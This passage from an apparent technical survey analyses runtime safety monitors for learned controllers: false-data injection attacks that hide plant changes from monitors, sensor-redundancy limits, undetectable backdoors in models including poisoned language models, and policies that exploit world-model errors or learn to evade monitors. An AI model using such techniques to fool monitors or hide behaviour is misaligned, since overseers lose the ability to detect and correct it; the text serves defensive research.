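An attacker often needs far fewer channels than that to keep the residual at zero. If he controls the channels that would show a particular change in the plant, he can send the monitor exactly the readings a healthy plant would produce. A better statistical test, a longer record or a faster computer then makes no difference.

The water tank with its single gauge is the simplest case. Suppose the depth is 70 cm and the controller adds nothing. The adversary diverts a stream so that the inflow is 3 cm per step, and makes the gauge under-report each step's rise by 2 cm. After eleven steps the gauge reads 81 cm, but the water has passed 100 cm and the tank is overflowing. An accurate gauge would have given the same readings with an inflow of 1 cm per step, which the model permits, so even the exact monitor derived from the tank's proof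 raises no alarm. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this one works even if the monitor has no tolerance for noise.

Two histories of a plant are *indistinguishable* if they produce the same readings, as the two here do. In the first, the inflow is 1 cm, the gauge is accurate and the tank is safe. In the second, the inflow is 3 cm, the gauge gives false readings and the tank overflows. A monitor that reads only this gauge raises an alarm in both histories or in neither. If it also uses random numbers, the probability of an alarm is the same in both. An alarm interrupts safe operation in the first history, but without one the tank overflows in the second.

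### False readings that agree with one another

A plant with many sensors seems harder to deceive, because false readings should conflict with true ones. Control centres for power grids relied on this. They estimate the state x of the grid from a list of meter readings z, using the linear model

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state and e is the meters' error. The estimate x̂ is the state that fits the readings best, and the test for bad data raises an alarm if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

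Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can get any error he likes past this test. He picks the error c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. No threshold can expose the attack without also raising an alarm on the honest readings.

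In a simplified grid, two lines carry 100 and 50 megawatts into a substation. One meter reads each line, and a third reads the total, so the honest readings are 100, 50 and 150. An attacker who changes only the first reading to 110 creates a conflict with the third. If he also changes the third to 160, the readings fit flows of 110 and 50. He must falsify every meter that his invented change would affect, which here is two of the three. In larger grids, the share can be much smaller. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

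Liu and colleagues concede that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and be able to manipulate the meters. They also used a linearized model of power flow, which is less accurate than the full nonlinear one.

The test they defeated compares only readings taken at the same moment. A monitor that also uses the plant's dynamics, as a consistency monitor does, is harder to deceive. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out by how much. They call the first kind of monitor static and the second dynamic. A static monitor misses an attack if, at each moment, some state would explain the readings, even if the plant could never move from one of these states to the next. To deceive a dynamic monitor, a single normal history has to explain all the readings. In symbols, the attack u is undetectable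 if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t,

where the left side is the output from the true initial state x₁ under attack, and the right side is the output from some initial state x₂ without an attack. Such attacks still exist for many plants. In one simulation, the attacker stole water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal supply network and altered the measurements to hide the loss.

Physical watermarking does not help against these attacks. In a linear plant, the response to the watermark adds to the rest of the output, so two histories that produce the same output without the watermark also produce the same output with it. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay attacks, which a watermark does expose, are not the worst case. The same argument applies to noise, since two histories that are indistinguishable without it remain so when the same random disturbances affect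 both.

### Why q false channels require 2q spare ones

More sensors can rule out indistinguishable histories, and the number needed follows from a majority vote. Suppose the tank has two gauges, one reading 80 cm and the other 95 cm. One must be false, but the readings don't show which. If a third gauge also reads 95 cm and at most one gauge is false, the depth must be 95 cm. If two gauges may be false, three are not enough, because the two that agree may be the false ones. Four can split two against two, so five are needed. In general, a majority vote needs 2q + 1 gauges to give the correct depth when up to q of them may be false.

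Sensors usually measure different things, so their number alone does not determine how many corrupted ones an estimator can tolerate. A plant is *observable* if its sensor readings over time determine its state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a plant *k-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. Without noise, an estimator can recover the exact state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

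Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved an equivalent condition that makes the factor of two easier to understand. Suppose the state changes as x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the honest readings are Cx(t). A difference v between two possible initial states shows on a sensor if that sensor's entry is nonzero in at least one of Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on. The state is recoverable if and only if every nonzero v shows on more than 2q sensors.

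Suppose the initial states x and x + v would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. The true initial state is x + v, and an adversary controls q of those sensors. The adversary makes those q sensors read as they would if the state were x, and leaves the other q alone. The readings are now consistent with state x + v and false readings from the adversary's q sensors, or with state x and false readings from the other q. Both explanations involve q false sensors, so the defender has no reason to prefer the correct one. Conversely, if two states can each explain the readings with at most q false sensors, the two states can produce different readings only on sensors that are false in at least one of the explanations, and there are at most 2q of those.

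The attacker therefore needs to compromise only half of the channels that show the change. The readings no longer look normal because they obviously conflict, but the conflict could equally well come from an attack on sensors that were reading correctly.

The grid with three meters fails this test for a single false meter. Suppose the readings are 100, 50 and 160. If at most one is false, the flows may be 110 and 50 (if the first meter is false), 100 and 60 (if the second is), or 100 and 50 (if the third is). Any change in the flows alters at least two readings, so a monitor can detect one false meter but cannot correct it. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove in general that some set of k corrupted components is impossible to identify if and only if some set of at most 2k is impossible to detect.

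However the sensors are arranged, the state can be recovered only if fewer than half of them are corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost all linear systems can tolerate as many corrupt sensors as this limit allows, which is three out of eight. The exceptions have measure zero, so a system with randomly chosen coefficients would almost never be one. Engineered systems often have symmetries, though, which may make them exceptions, and a change that is barely detectable in theory may be far too small to distinguish from noise.

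The analysis also assumes that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed, on the grounds that taking over a sensor takes longer than estimating the state. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is computationally hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose an efficient approximation, but its guarantee requires a stronger condition on the plant.

### What a safety monitor has to know

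A monitor in a Simplex architecture only has to decide whether the state has crossed the trigger, the boundary at which the fallback takes over. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks how much redundancy this decision requires. The paper is a single-author preprint whose code was not yet public. It concerns learned controllers that balance load between the cells of a mobile phone network. Many of the measurements come from customers' handsets, which an adversary can buy, while others come from counters inside the base stations that the adversary can't alter.

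The theorem assumes a linear plant, noiseless sensors, a monitor that reacts without delay, and an adversary who corrupts a fixed set of at most q channels. A monitor that never interrupts the plant while it is still inside the monitor's trigger boundary keeps the plant safe against every such attack, whatever the learned controller does, if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

The "if" part follows from the earlier results, because the monitor can work out the true state and compare it with the trigger. For the "only if" part, Al-Eryani uses the same split as before. If some change shows on only 2q channels, the adversary erases it from half of them. The readings are then consistent both with the plant being safely inside its trigger and with it leaving the safe set. The monitor is not allowed to interrupt in the first case, so it can't interrupt in the second, where it receives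 the same readings.

This argument holds only if the learned controller can push the plant in the hidden direction. In a simulated ring of six cells, the controller needed at least three actuators to do so. When a controller can't push the plant in that direction, the attack fails, even though the sensors would not have revealed it.

A second version of the theorem needs less redundancy. Suppose safety depends only on some output Hx, such as the load on one critical cell (this H is unrelated to the matrix in the grid example). Changes that don't affect Hx can then stay hidden without harm. The condition becomes that, after any 2q channels are removed, every change that alters Hx still shows up in the remaining channels.

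On the six-cell ring with eight channels, the network tolerated one corrupted channel when every cell's load mattered, two when only one cell's load did, and three when only the total load did. Among 32 simulated networks, monitoring the total load raised the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate in 78% of cases, but in none of the four networks arranged as a chain. Higher tolerance alone is not enough reason to monitor only the total load, because the total can be normal while one cell is badly overloaded, and such a monitor probably would not prevent that.

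### Safety at the price of availability

The theorem covers only monitors that never interrupt a plant inside its trigger. Safety is easier to achieve without this restriction. A *set-valued monitor* computes every state that could explain the readings with at most q false channels, and calls the fallback as soon as any of these states lies beyond the trigger. If the adversary controls at most q channels, the true state is always in this set, so the monitor can't miss a crossing.

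In the grid with three meters, the readings 100, 50 and 160 left three possible pairs of flows. If each line can carry 120 megawatts, all three pairs are safe and the monitor doesn't need to act, even though it can't identify the false meter. If the limit is 105 megawatts, the first line might be over it, at 110, so the monitor triggers the fallback, perhaps unnecessarily.

Al-Eryani tested five monitors on the six-cell ring. The adversary controlled two channels, one more than the network tolerates, and pushed the load in a direction that showed on four channels. The load is scaled so that a deviation of 1 from the target counts as an overload.

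| Monitor | Plant leaves the safe set | Largest deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on one possible state, chosen by the adversary | step 16 | 52.9 | never |
| Acts on an ordinary least-squares estimate | no | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Calls the fallback whenever the possible states disagree | no | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Set-valued | no | 0.580 | step 13 |
| Set-valued, but uses an outdated estimate | step 16 | 18.5 | step 18 |

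The first monitor's estimate fit the readings and steadily approached zero while the true load passed the limit. When the plant left the safe set, the estimate was too low by a factor of 65. The set-valued monitor kept the plant safe and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the more cautious monitor in the third row did. The last row shows how much timing matters. The estimator needs several readings to work out a state, which is some steps old by then. Deviations in this simulated network can grow by nearly half in each step, so the monitor has to project the estimate forward to the present.

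Ordinary least squares also prevented an overload, only one step later than the set-valued monitor, but this doesn't make it a safe choice. It blends the true and false readings, and the two channels that the adversary left alone were enough to raise the estimate. If the adversary had controlled all four channels on which the change shows, the readings would have exactly matched those of a healthy network, and least squares would have failed. A set-valued monitor built to withstand two false channels would also have failed, because its set of candidate states would no longer have included the true one.

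*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) independently supports the set-valued approach. It proves that if a plant is q-sparse observable, which is half the redundancy needed to recover the state, any attack leaves only a finite number of possible initial states. With less redundancy, some attack leaves infinitely many. In the three-meter grid, one false meter left three candidates. Two false meters would leave one correct reading for two unknown flows, so infinitely many candidates would remain.

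Even when only finitely many explanations fit the readings, they may be far apart. If the attacker raises the third reading in the grid to 1,000, in one explanation the first line carries 950 megawatts, so the set-valued monitor has to trigger the fallback even though the grid is healthy. At this level of redundancy, an attacker can therefore choose when the fallback runs, and can use this as the first step of a larger attack.

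With noise, the theorem is no longer an equivalence, and Al-Eryani replaces it with a bound. Suppose the total size of the noise over the estimation window is at most s. Let γ measure how strongly the least visible safety-relevant change still shows after the removal of the worst 2q channels. Any two states that explain the same readings then differ in the safety output by at most

D = 2s/γ.

The set-valued monitor remains safe for any γ. But for the learned controller to run undisturbed whenever the true output is below τ₀, the trigger τ must be at least D above τ₀. With γ = 0.913, τ₀ = 0.20 and τ = 0.30, the gap is large enough for a noise level of 0.03, where D is 0.066, but not for 0.1, where D is 0.22. If γ is zero, no finite gap is enough. Insufficient redundancy therefore reduces availability first, and safety suffers only if the designers refuse to accept that loss.

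The exchange also requires a fallback that is safe for *every* state that the readings allow. Draining the tank qualifies, because it prevents an overflow at any depth and doesn't require a gauge. Other plants may have no such fallback. If a vehicle's readings fit both an obstacle just ahead and a truck close behind, neither braking nor keeping speed is safe in both cases. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) makes this condition explicit for nonlinear plants. Its safety filter keeps the plant safe under 2q-sparse observability. If the plant has only q-sparse observability, the filter keeps it safe provided that some action is acceptable for all candidate states at every moment, which is generally difficult to check in advance.

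### What trusted channels buy

Trusted channels let a monitor keep both safety and availability. If the tank has one gauge that the adversary can't alter, the monitor can ignore all the others, however many the adversary controls. Without a trusted gauge, the monitor needs two more gauges to outvote each additional false one.

Al-Eryani measured the effect on the six-cell ring, which has six handset channels and a varying number of trusted counters. The table gives the largest number of corrupted channels at which the monitor can still recover the state.

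| Trusted counters | Do they determine the state on their own? | Tolerable number if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerable number if only handset channels may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | yes | 3 | 6 |

Adding the third counter raises the tolerable number of corrupted channels from 1 to 6, which is all the handset channels. The number rises this much because three counters can determine the state without the handset data. This result holds only if the adversary cannot reach the counters, which depends on isolating their hardware and software. If the adversary might corrupt a counter as well, adding the third raises the number only from 1 to 2.

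The position of the counters also matters. Two neighbouring counters tolerated two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated only one. Evenly spread sensors can all miss the same pattern of loads. The opposite arrangement may work better in another network, so designers have to calculate the best positions for each one.

A monitor without any trusted channel has no reliable data to check against, even if it compares many sources. Some proposals for supervising groups of AI agents score each agent by how well its reports agree with what the others expect. Al-Eryani built such a score for five agents that each read some of the network's channels. When one agent was simply wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the attack on the measurements, every agent reasoned correctly from false data and their reports agreed. No score fell below 0.48, even when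 the network left its safe set at step 16.

An adversary can still cause harm when the counters are trusted and accurate, for example by using phones to place real calls that overload a cell. The monitor can respond in this case because the counters report the actual load. In a simulation, the fallback kept the network safe with up to two additional calls or data sessions per period but not with five, because it could not shed enough load.

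Al-Eryani's figures come from small simulated networks, and the tolerable number is sensitive to how engineers calculate it. The exact test counts a change as visible if its visibility is above zero. For the ring with two counters, this test gave the correct answer of one channel on the true model, but three on a model fitted to 400 recorded samples with an error of only 0.14%. The ring's symmetry hides certain changes completely, and even a tiny modelling error breaks the symmetry and makes them seem visible. An operator who relied on the fitted model would have thought the network far better protected than it was. Requiring a visibility of at least 0.001 restored the correct answer.

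Inaccurate models also handicap the attacker, who needs a model to calculate what to erase from each channel. Al-Eryani gave the attacker models with random errors in 400 trials. An error of 1% left enough of a trace on honest channels to expose the attack in 92% of trials, and an error of 0.5% did so in 76%. But the fit to 400 samples was more accurate than either of these models, so an attacker who can record the same data for long enough may be able to learn a good enough model.

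### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A learned component can also hide departures if it contains a *backdoor*, a secret weakness that someone plants during training. The model may contain evidence of the backdoor that would take an impossibly long computation to find, whereas a sensor attack can leave no trace in the readings.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Testing the classifier on ordinary applications doesn't reveal the backdoor, because practically none of them contain such a change.

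Their first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company gives the classifier a hidden step that checks whether the last digits of an input are a valid signature of the rest. If they are, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it answers as the original would. They prove that no efficient algorithm will find even one input on which the two classifiers differ if it can only submit inputs and read the answers. Finding one would require forging a signature. For the same reason, somebody who has collected many such inputs still can't make a new one, so blocking the known ones is of little use.

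An inspector who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check. The second theorem covers inspectors with full access, but only for particular training methods. One is the random Fourier features algorithm, which transforms the data with randomly chosen cosine functions and then fits a simple classifier. The company runs this algorithm correctly on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honest classifier, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar theorem covers random neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a large, fully connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

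Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove the second kind of result for today's large networks. Cryptographers believe these assumptions but have not proved them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

If a training method produces robust classifiers but allows a backdoor of the second kind, no efficient test can correctly certify that its classifiers are robust. Somebody could use the backdoor to build a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest one, but in which every input has a dangerous variant. A correct test that certified the honest classifier would have to reject the backdoored one, so it would distinguish the two, which no efficient test can do.

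How a backdoor enters a model can affect whether a defender can find it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model the secret rule that identifies a trigger. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples could use the same training process to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both remained at chance when a cryptographic problem protected the rule. However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers and may have none before the first attack.

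Defenders who can't detect a backdoor can still try to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and require proof that the company used them, or add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger. Adding noise works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise can design a trigger to survive it. Retraining the model a little may not help, because backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

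How much a backdoor weakens runtime protection depends mainly on which component contains it. Al-Eryani's theorem holds for any behavior of the learned controller within its physical limits. The proof therefore already covers a backdoor in the controller, as long as the monitor can determine the safety output and the fallback works. A learned detector has no such protection. If a backdoor makes it score every triggered input as familiar, it won't raise an alarm even when trusted sensors give it accurate readings.

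## When the controller itself searches for the model's errors

A controller can steer into states that its world model describes incorrectly even if nobody has planted a backdoor or tampered with a sensor. This can happen when the controller compares many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted result. A plan may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its result, and overestimation matters more as the controller compares more plans.

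### How choosing the best plan selects for error

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Even if an analyst's estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average. In the paper's simplest example, retold in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect its true value to be 0.85 below the estimate.

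Suppose a planner compares a million equally good plans, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the largest error, because the plans differ in nothing else. A single error exceeds 4.75σ with a probability of one in a million, so the largest of a million errors should be close to that. Its average is about 4.9σ. For n plans, the average grows only about as fast as √(2 log n), from 3.2σ for a thousand plans to 6.1σ for a billion.

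Screening the plans with a monitor does not remove this effect. Suppose each error is the sum of a part d that the monitor can detect and an independent part h that it can't, with standard deviations σ_d and σ_h. Even if the monitor corrects every prediction perfectly for d, the planner still picks the plan with the largest h, and the corrected prediction for that plan is too high by 4.9σ_h on average.

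The screening can even increase the hidden error. Let σ_d be 4 and σ_h be 3, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5. Without screening, the model overrates the chosen plan by about 24.3. On average, h contributes 9/25 of this, or 8.8, and d contributes the rest. Perfect screening reduces the total by 40%, to 14.6, but the hidden part rises from 8.8 to the full 14.6 because the planner now ranks the plans by hidden error alone. If the monitor rejects nine-tenths of the plans instead of correcting them, the planner still has 100,000 to choose from, and the average hidden error of the chosen plan falls only to 4.4σ_h, or 13.2.

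These figures depend on the assumptions. In a correction to some of their numbers, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. A million plans that share errors also amount to fewer than a million independent draws. However, large errors may be more common than under a normal distribution. If errors follow a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the largest error among a million plans averages 9.7σ.

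A plan that the model overrates isn't necessarily unsafe, but searching affects safety checks in the same way. Suppose many filling schedules for the water tank would all reach 101 cm, and the model's prediction of the peak has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A schedule passes the check if its predicted peak is at most 100 cm. The check rejects 97.7% of these unsafe schedules, but a planner that tries one after another until one passes needs only 44 attempts on average.

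### A policy trained inside its own simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a neural network on recordings of random play to simulate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the game.

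In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that makes its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
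| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. More randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. The first row overstates how much the controller's search contributed, because at a temperature of 0.1 the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, as Ha and Schmidhuber explain in the longer account, *World Models* (2018).

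*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes in retrospect that in this case, as with any agent trained in a world model, the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network. Restricting the search to good policies does not solve the problem in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that practically every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, even among policies that stay fixed over time and come within a small margin of the best.

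### Making uncertain states expensive

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour. The policy gathers no new experience that could correct the model, so researchers have developed *pessimistic* methods, which discourage the policy from entering states where the model may be wrong.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the policy instead learns to maximize

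r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error. The penalty comes from a comparison between the predicted and the true total reward. Let d(s, a) be the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let γ be the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If no reward exceeds r_max, an error of d at one step can change the expected total by at most γ·d·r_max/(1 − γ). So if λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ) and u is at least as large as d everywhere, the penalized total in the model never exceeds the true total.

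With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99. The penalty for a possible error of 0.01 is then 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a single step. Under these conditions, a policy can't gain by finding a state whose value the model overestimates, because the penalty is at least as large as the overestimate.

This argument requires u to be a true upper bound on the error, and if we had such a bound, we would already know where the model can be trusted. In practice, Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose λ. The estimate can be small where all the networks are confident but wrong.

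The penalty often raises scores a great deal, but it can also lower them. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle, although its log contained only attempts to run straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best run in the log scored 2,312. On a log of mixed-quality runs by a one-legged hopping robot, however, the average score was 24 with the penalty and 56 without it.

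Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit instead. A detector labels a pair of state and action "known" only if the model's error d there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any other pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which costs it a fixed amount at every step. If all rewards lie between −R and R and the model has the right starting states, the total predicted by this pessimistic model exceeds the true one by at most

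2γRα/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.001, this is about 20, while the largest possible total is 100. Even an error guaranteed to be at most one part in a thousand can therefore add up to a serious overestimate over a long run. The practical version of the detector has no such guarantee. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it labels a pair unknown if the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold.

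### Errors that score as certain

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such scores detect the errors that a policy exploits. They trained policies in learned models without any penalty and selected the policies whose performance the models overestimated most. They then replayed the models' transitions in the true simulator and compared the real errors with the scores by rank correlation, where 1 means that a score put all transitions in the right order of error and 0 means that it was useless for ordering them.

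For a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.82 on logs from other policies, but only 0.61 on runs of the exploiting policies. The correlation for the score used in *MOPO* fell from 0.78 to 0.58. For the hopping robot, the correlation for the ensemble's standard deviation stayed at 0.79. Exploitation can therefore make the scores worse, though it does not always, and the ordinary test on other logs did not show which robot would be affected. These policies were also not trained to avoid a bad score. A policy trained with the penalty is, so its remaining errors are probably harder for the same score to detect.

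*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that prediction error outside the logged data usually correlates strongly with an ensemble's uncertainty, but that inaccurate estimates of that uncertainty often degrade the methods that rely on them.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show one way a wrong prediction can look certain. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never showed it entering one of the hazards. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it wrongly predicted that the car would jump out of the hazard to a safe position, and this predicted state looked entirely familiar.

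A detector that examines only predicted states will tend to miss such errors. In a related experiment with the car, a safety filter with this kind of detector classified 44% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for a filter that scored the whole transition by ensemble disagreement. A detector's input can thus matter more than how carefully its designers set the threshold.

### Whether the policy learns against the monitor

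A monitor's results on one policy may not carry over to another, because the policies may have had different opportunities to adapt to it. The defender's best case is a monitor that is not used in training. Seo and colleagues tested this case with a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Their filter, UNISafe, overrides an action if the world model predicts that it will lead to failure or to a state where the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. An otherwise similar filter, LatentSafe, overrides actions only for predicted failures.

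| Policy | Failures without a filter | With LatentSafe | With UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained to imitate safe runs | 44% | 51% | 15% |

LatentSafe made the imitating policy fail more often, probably because its fallback comes from a search through the world model and can choose actions that look safe in the model but aren't. UNISafe reduced failures for both policies but left more attempts unfinished (28% instead of 4% for the imitating policy). On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of runs with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe.

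Pessimistic methods make the problem harder by including the monitor's score in the reward. The policy then learns to avoid bad scores while doing its task, so it benefits only from exploiting errors that score well. Seo and colleagues trained a policy for the block task with LOMPO, a pessimistic method for images, and penalized it for the ensemble's disagreement. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding UNISafe as a separate filter reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%.

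This shows that a penalty alone is a poor safety limit. It does not show that a penalty makes policies less safe, because the same policy trained without the penalty could not do anything meaningful. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it cannot override a filter. The same kind of disagreement score was much more useful for limiting actions than for penalizing them, although more than a quarter of the runs still failed.

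The size of the penalty also matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on a log of expert walking. A penalty weight of 1.0 kept the uncertainty under control and let the policy learn. With a weight of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the world model but failed badly on real dynamics, so nobody could have chosen the right weight from those rewards.

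Recent systems train robots in models that generate video, where the error may concern success itself. *WoVR* (2026) reports that errors build up over long simulated runs until the model shows physically wrong but plausible events, and even successes that would not have happened. A policy that learns from such runs moves towards imaginary success. *HaWMPO* (2026) therefore trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip of eight frames is. Its training target is

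1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄)/4,

where the four q's, each between 0 and 1, measure image quality and how well the clip's content, depth and motion match a recording of the same actions. The target depends on recordings, so it exists only for actions that somebody has already taken. For a new action, the policy optimizer relies on the network's guess, which can have exploitable errors of its own.

The hardest case for the defender is a policy that can predict the monitor's response at runtime. Such a policy could discard plans that would raise an alarm and choose among the rest, repeating the selection calculation at every decision without further training. None of the experiments above tests this directly. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller comes closest, because it received the simulator's internal state as an input. They considered this equivalent to seeing a game engine's memory, and thought it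 helped the controller find policies that fool the simulator. But they trained no controller for the fireball game without this access, and the simulator was not a monitor, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

### Searching less

Limiting the amount of optimization reduces the selection effect only slowly. To halve the average overestimate for a million equally good plans, a designer would have to reduce their number to about 80, and the remaining overestimate of 2.4σ may still be dangerous. Such a small set might not contain a good plan, so a designer who wants strong performance from a planner can't give up that much search.

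Limiting how far ahead the planner looks has a more precise justification. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when a model and reality can rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality over all states and actions. No such pair of policies exists if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

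H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the safe horizon is between 10 and 11 steps, and for ε = 1 it is about 33. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so doubling the horizon requires a model four times as accurate.

δ is the model's worst error in any state, including states that the log never reached. In the tank with the undiscovered return pipe, the model excludes what happens above 90 cm, so δ is 1 and H is only 1 + ε. A designer who doesn't know about the pipe will use a much smaller δ and calculate a horizon that is far too long.

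*WoVR* starts simulated runs near the critical moments of a task, so that fewer errors build up before the policy reaches them. But shorter runs are not always better. Lu and colleagues usually got better performance from much longer runs when they also increased the penalty, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the explicit penalty altogether. These results concern average reward, so they don't show which approach is safer.

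### Holding the monitor back

The earlier example with σ_d = 4 and σ_h = 3 supports keeping the monitor out of the training signal. Without screening, the chosen plan has an average detectable error of 15.6, almost four standard deviations. A monitor that first checks the plan at run time should detect such an error easily. After perfect screening, the chosen plan has no more detectable error than a plan picked at random, so the monitor has nothing to detect at run time.

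But a policy trained without any penalty may be useless, as the one for the block task was. A designer could train with one score and keep another for run time. This would help only if the second score detects errors that the first one misses, and two ensembles trained on the same log may share all its gaps.

Developers can also accidentally select for policies that evade the monitor if they discard those that raise alarms and train new ones. Suppose the monitor detects nine in ten exploiting policies and never raises a false alarm. If one trained policy in ten exploits the model, about 1% of the policies that pass are exploiting it, but that share rises to 47% if nine in ten trained policies exploit the model. Repeated training is therefore fairly harmless when exploitation is rare, but an alarm on almost every attempt is a reason to change the training method instead of trying again.

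### Retraining on the states the policy visits

A designer can also correct the model where the policy has found errors. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) improves a robot policy inside a video world model, then updates the model with runs of the improved policy. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the model needs this update because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. The simulator also has to learn from failed attempts, because otherwise it may show success after a wrong action.

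In the tank, a few steps above 90 cm would reveal the extra 2 cm that the return pipe adds per step, and the retrained model would include it. But this data has to come from the real tank. At a depth of 95 cm, the old model permits the controller to add 4 cm. With 1 cm of inflow and 2 cm from the pipe, the tank overflows on the same step that reveals the error. Retraining therefore works best where failures do little damage or where first visits to new states have a large safety margin. The next policy will then search the corrected model for any remaining errors.

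### Staying where the data are

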